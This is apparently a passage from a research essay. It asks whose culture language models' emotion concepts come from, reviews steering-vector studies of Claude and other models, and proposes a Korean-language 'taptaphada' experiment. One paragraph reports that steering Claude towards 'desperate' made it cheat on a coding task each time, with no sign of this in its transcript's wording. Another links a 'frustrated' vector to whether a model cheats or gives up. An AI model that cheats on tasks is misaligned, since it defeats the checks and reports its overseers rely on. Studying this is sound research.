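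How a researcher introduces the language also matters. Across eight models and 12 languages, *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* found that models recommended confrontation more often when playing a native speaker than when writing in that speaker's language. Because the two rates differ, at most one can match how often native speakers would recommend it. This section's answer would be wrong if switching languages changed a model's emotional judgements no more than rewording the question did, or brought them no closer to those of the language's speakers.

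The concepts might also be a blend that no community uses. Claude's similarity ratings in Korean resembled a mixture of Korean and English speakers' ratings, with English speakers' counting for more. When Hu and colleagues asked models why an employee kept arriving late, ERNIE gave higher ratings than GPT-4o both to causes in the individual and to causes in the group, although people who favour one kind usually give less weight to the other. ERNIE may simply tend to give high ratings. But if it does mix the two kinds of explanation, the mixture could carry over into emotion, because whom a person blames affects whether they get angry.

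Studies of models' internals give little evidence on whether their emotion concepts are English or a blend of several cultures' concepts. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared each language's direction for positive and negative sentiment with a direction built from all the languages together. The cosine similarities were mostly above 0.98, and the lowest was 0.94, for Javanese in one model. These figures are raised by the fact that the combined direction includes the separate ones, and Radwan and colleagues found much lower agreement between languages. Neither result does much to settle the question, because sentiment is little more than valence, which English-based and blended concepts would share.

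A blend is also easy to mistake for a poor copy of English concepts. To refute the claim that no community uses the blend, researchers would need to find a community whose judgements match the model's about as well as two halves of that community match each other. Korean Americans and other bicultural groups are good candidates because some of their members fit two emotional patterns at once and may already use the blend.

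A fourth possibility is that the emotions would be those of the assistant character that the developer trained. Hu and colleagues' "service persona" suggests this, as does the effect of assistant training on Claude. Across a set of emotionally challenging and neutral prompts, training made the "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" vectors more active just before Claude replied, and the "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic" vectors less active. This is nearly the opposite of the relentless cheerfulness that Hu and colleagues describe. If a character shapes a model's emotions, Anthropic's and Baidu's characters would shape them differently, and neither need resemble a national culture.

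The vectors, however, seem to form before the assistant character does. They respond in much the same way to the Assistant, the user and invented people called Person 1 and Person 2. In the version of Claude from before assistant training, steering changed preferences as predictably as in the finished one, with a correlation of 0.87. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports the same kind of arrangement in Gemma-2-27b, which had no assistant training. Assistant training appears to affect which concepts a model tends to apply more than which concepts it has. If a model interpreted the same situations in the same way, in each language, before and after assistant training, the assistant answer would not explain even that tendency.

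The most sceptical answer is that the concepts would belong to no culture, because no community corrects the model's use of them. Philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein hold that a word has a correct use only where other people can notice and correct mistakes. When a child calls a tantrum "sad", for example, a parent who can see what happened soon corrects the word. Training penalises a model for every poor prediction of what a Korean writer wrote next, and raters mark down replies that misread a user, but these corrections mostly concern other people's emotions. When a model writes "I feel content", a rater can judge whether the sentence is suitable but not whether it is true.

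A reader may find nothing in a model's text to correct. In one of the coding tasks, steering Claude towards "desperate" made it cheat every time, yet the wording of the transcript that Sofroniew and colleagues print shows no desperation. Emotion vectors might eventually let people check a model's self-descriptions, much as a parent checks a child's words against the child's face. This answer would be doubtful if Korean speakers corrected a model on a few uses of a word and the model then used the word as they do in new cases, including cases about itself.

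### One message in two languages

These answers lead to different predictions about the same upsetting message. Suppose someone writes in English, "I've asked my brother three times to open the letter about our mother's hospital bill, and he still hasn't. I'm so frustrated." A Korean user sends the same message but ends it with *taptaphada*, which "frustrated" only roughly translates.

On Anthropic's list, "frustrated" is in the "Hostile Anger" cluster, with "furious" and "hateful", while "stuck" and "trapped" are in "Despair and Shame". The Korean message might activate the vectors for "frustrated", "stuck" and "trapped". That could mean the model has a concept of *taptaphada*, or only that it has translated the word into three English ones.

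To find out, researchers could ask Korean writers for stories about people who feel *taptaphada* that don't use the word, and build a vector from them. They would do the same for words with good English equivalents, such as *hwanada*, "to be angry". Subtracting the average of all the Korean vectors would remove most of what comes from the text being in Korean. They could then fit each Korean vector with the best combination of the 171 English ones and measure how much is left over. If 20 percent of *hwanada* and 22 percent of *taptaphada* were left over, the English concepts would cover *taptaphada* about as well as they cover a word with a good English equivalent. If the figures were 20 and 50 percent, the model would probably have learned something from Korean that the English list misses. The result for one word might be a fluke, so researchers could use Jung and colleagues' classifier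 to find others to test.

The replies would provide further evidence. Korean and English speakers would first say, without seeing any replies, how upset the writer is, who is at fault and what would help.

| If the concepts are | Researchers should find that |
|---|---|
| those of English speakers | the model treats the Korean message as it treats "frustrated", even where Korean readers see a difference |
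| those of the prompt's language | its reading of each message matches that language's speakers, and the match survives rewording |
| a blend | its reading falls between the two groups in both languages, so *taptaphada* also affects how it reads the English message |
| those of the assistant character | both messages get much the same reply, but a version from before assistant training treats them differently |
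| no community's | it applies *taptaphada* to cases that Korean speakers reject, and correcting one case does not help with the next |

A third message, in Korean but using *hwanada*, would help separate the effect of the word from the effect of the language. If the model's reply to this message differed from its reply to the English one as much as its reply to the *taptaphada* message did, the lack of an English word for *taptaphada* would not be the cause.

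Even the clearest result would concern the model's understanding of the user's emotions rather than any emotions of its own. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude represents the current speaker's emotion and the other party's along almost unrelated directions. When a user described being fired or ignoring chest pains, the "loving" vector became more active just before Claude's reply, whatever the user felt. A model could therefore understand a user's *taptaphada* perfectly and still reply with a different emotion.

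To learn which concept would make up an emotion of the model's own, researchers would have to obstruct the model while it worked on a task. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "frustrated" vector was active during training when Claude was operating a computer program that did not respond as expected. Researchers could repeat that task with Korean menus and instructions from a Korean user. If the *taptaphada* vector then predicted whether the model kept trying, cheated or gave up better than the "frustrated" vector did, the Korean concept would be influencing the model's behavior as Anthropic found English concepts did. This would not show whether the model also felt anything.
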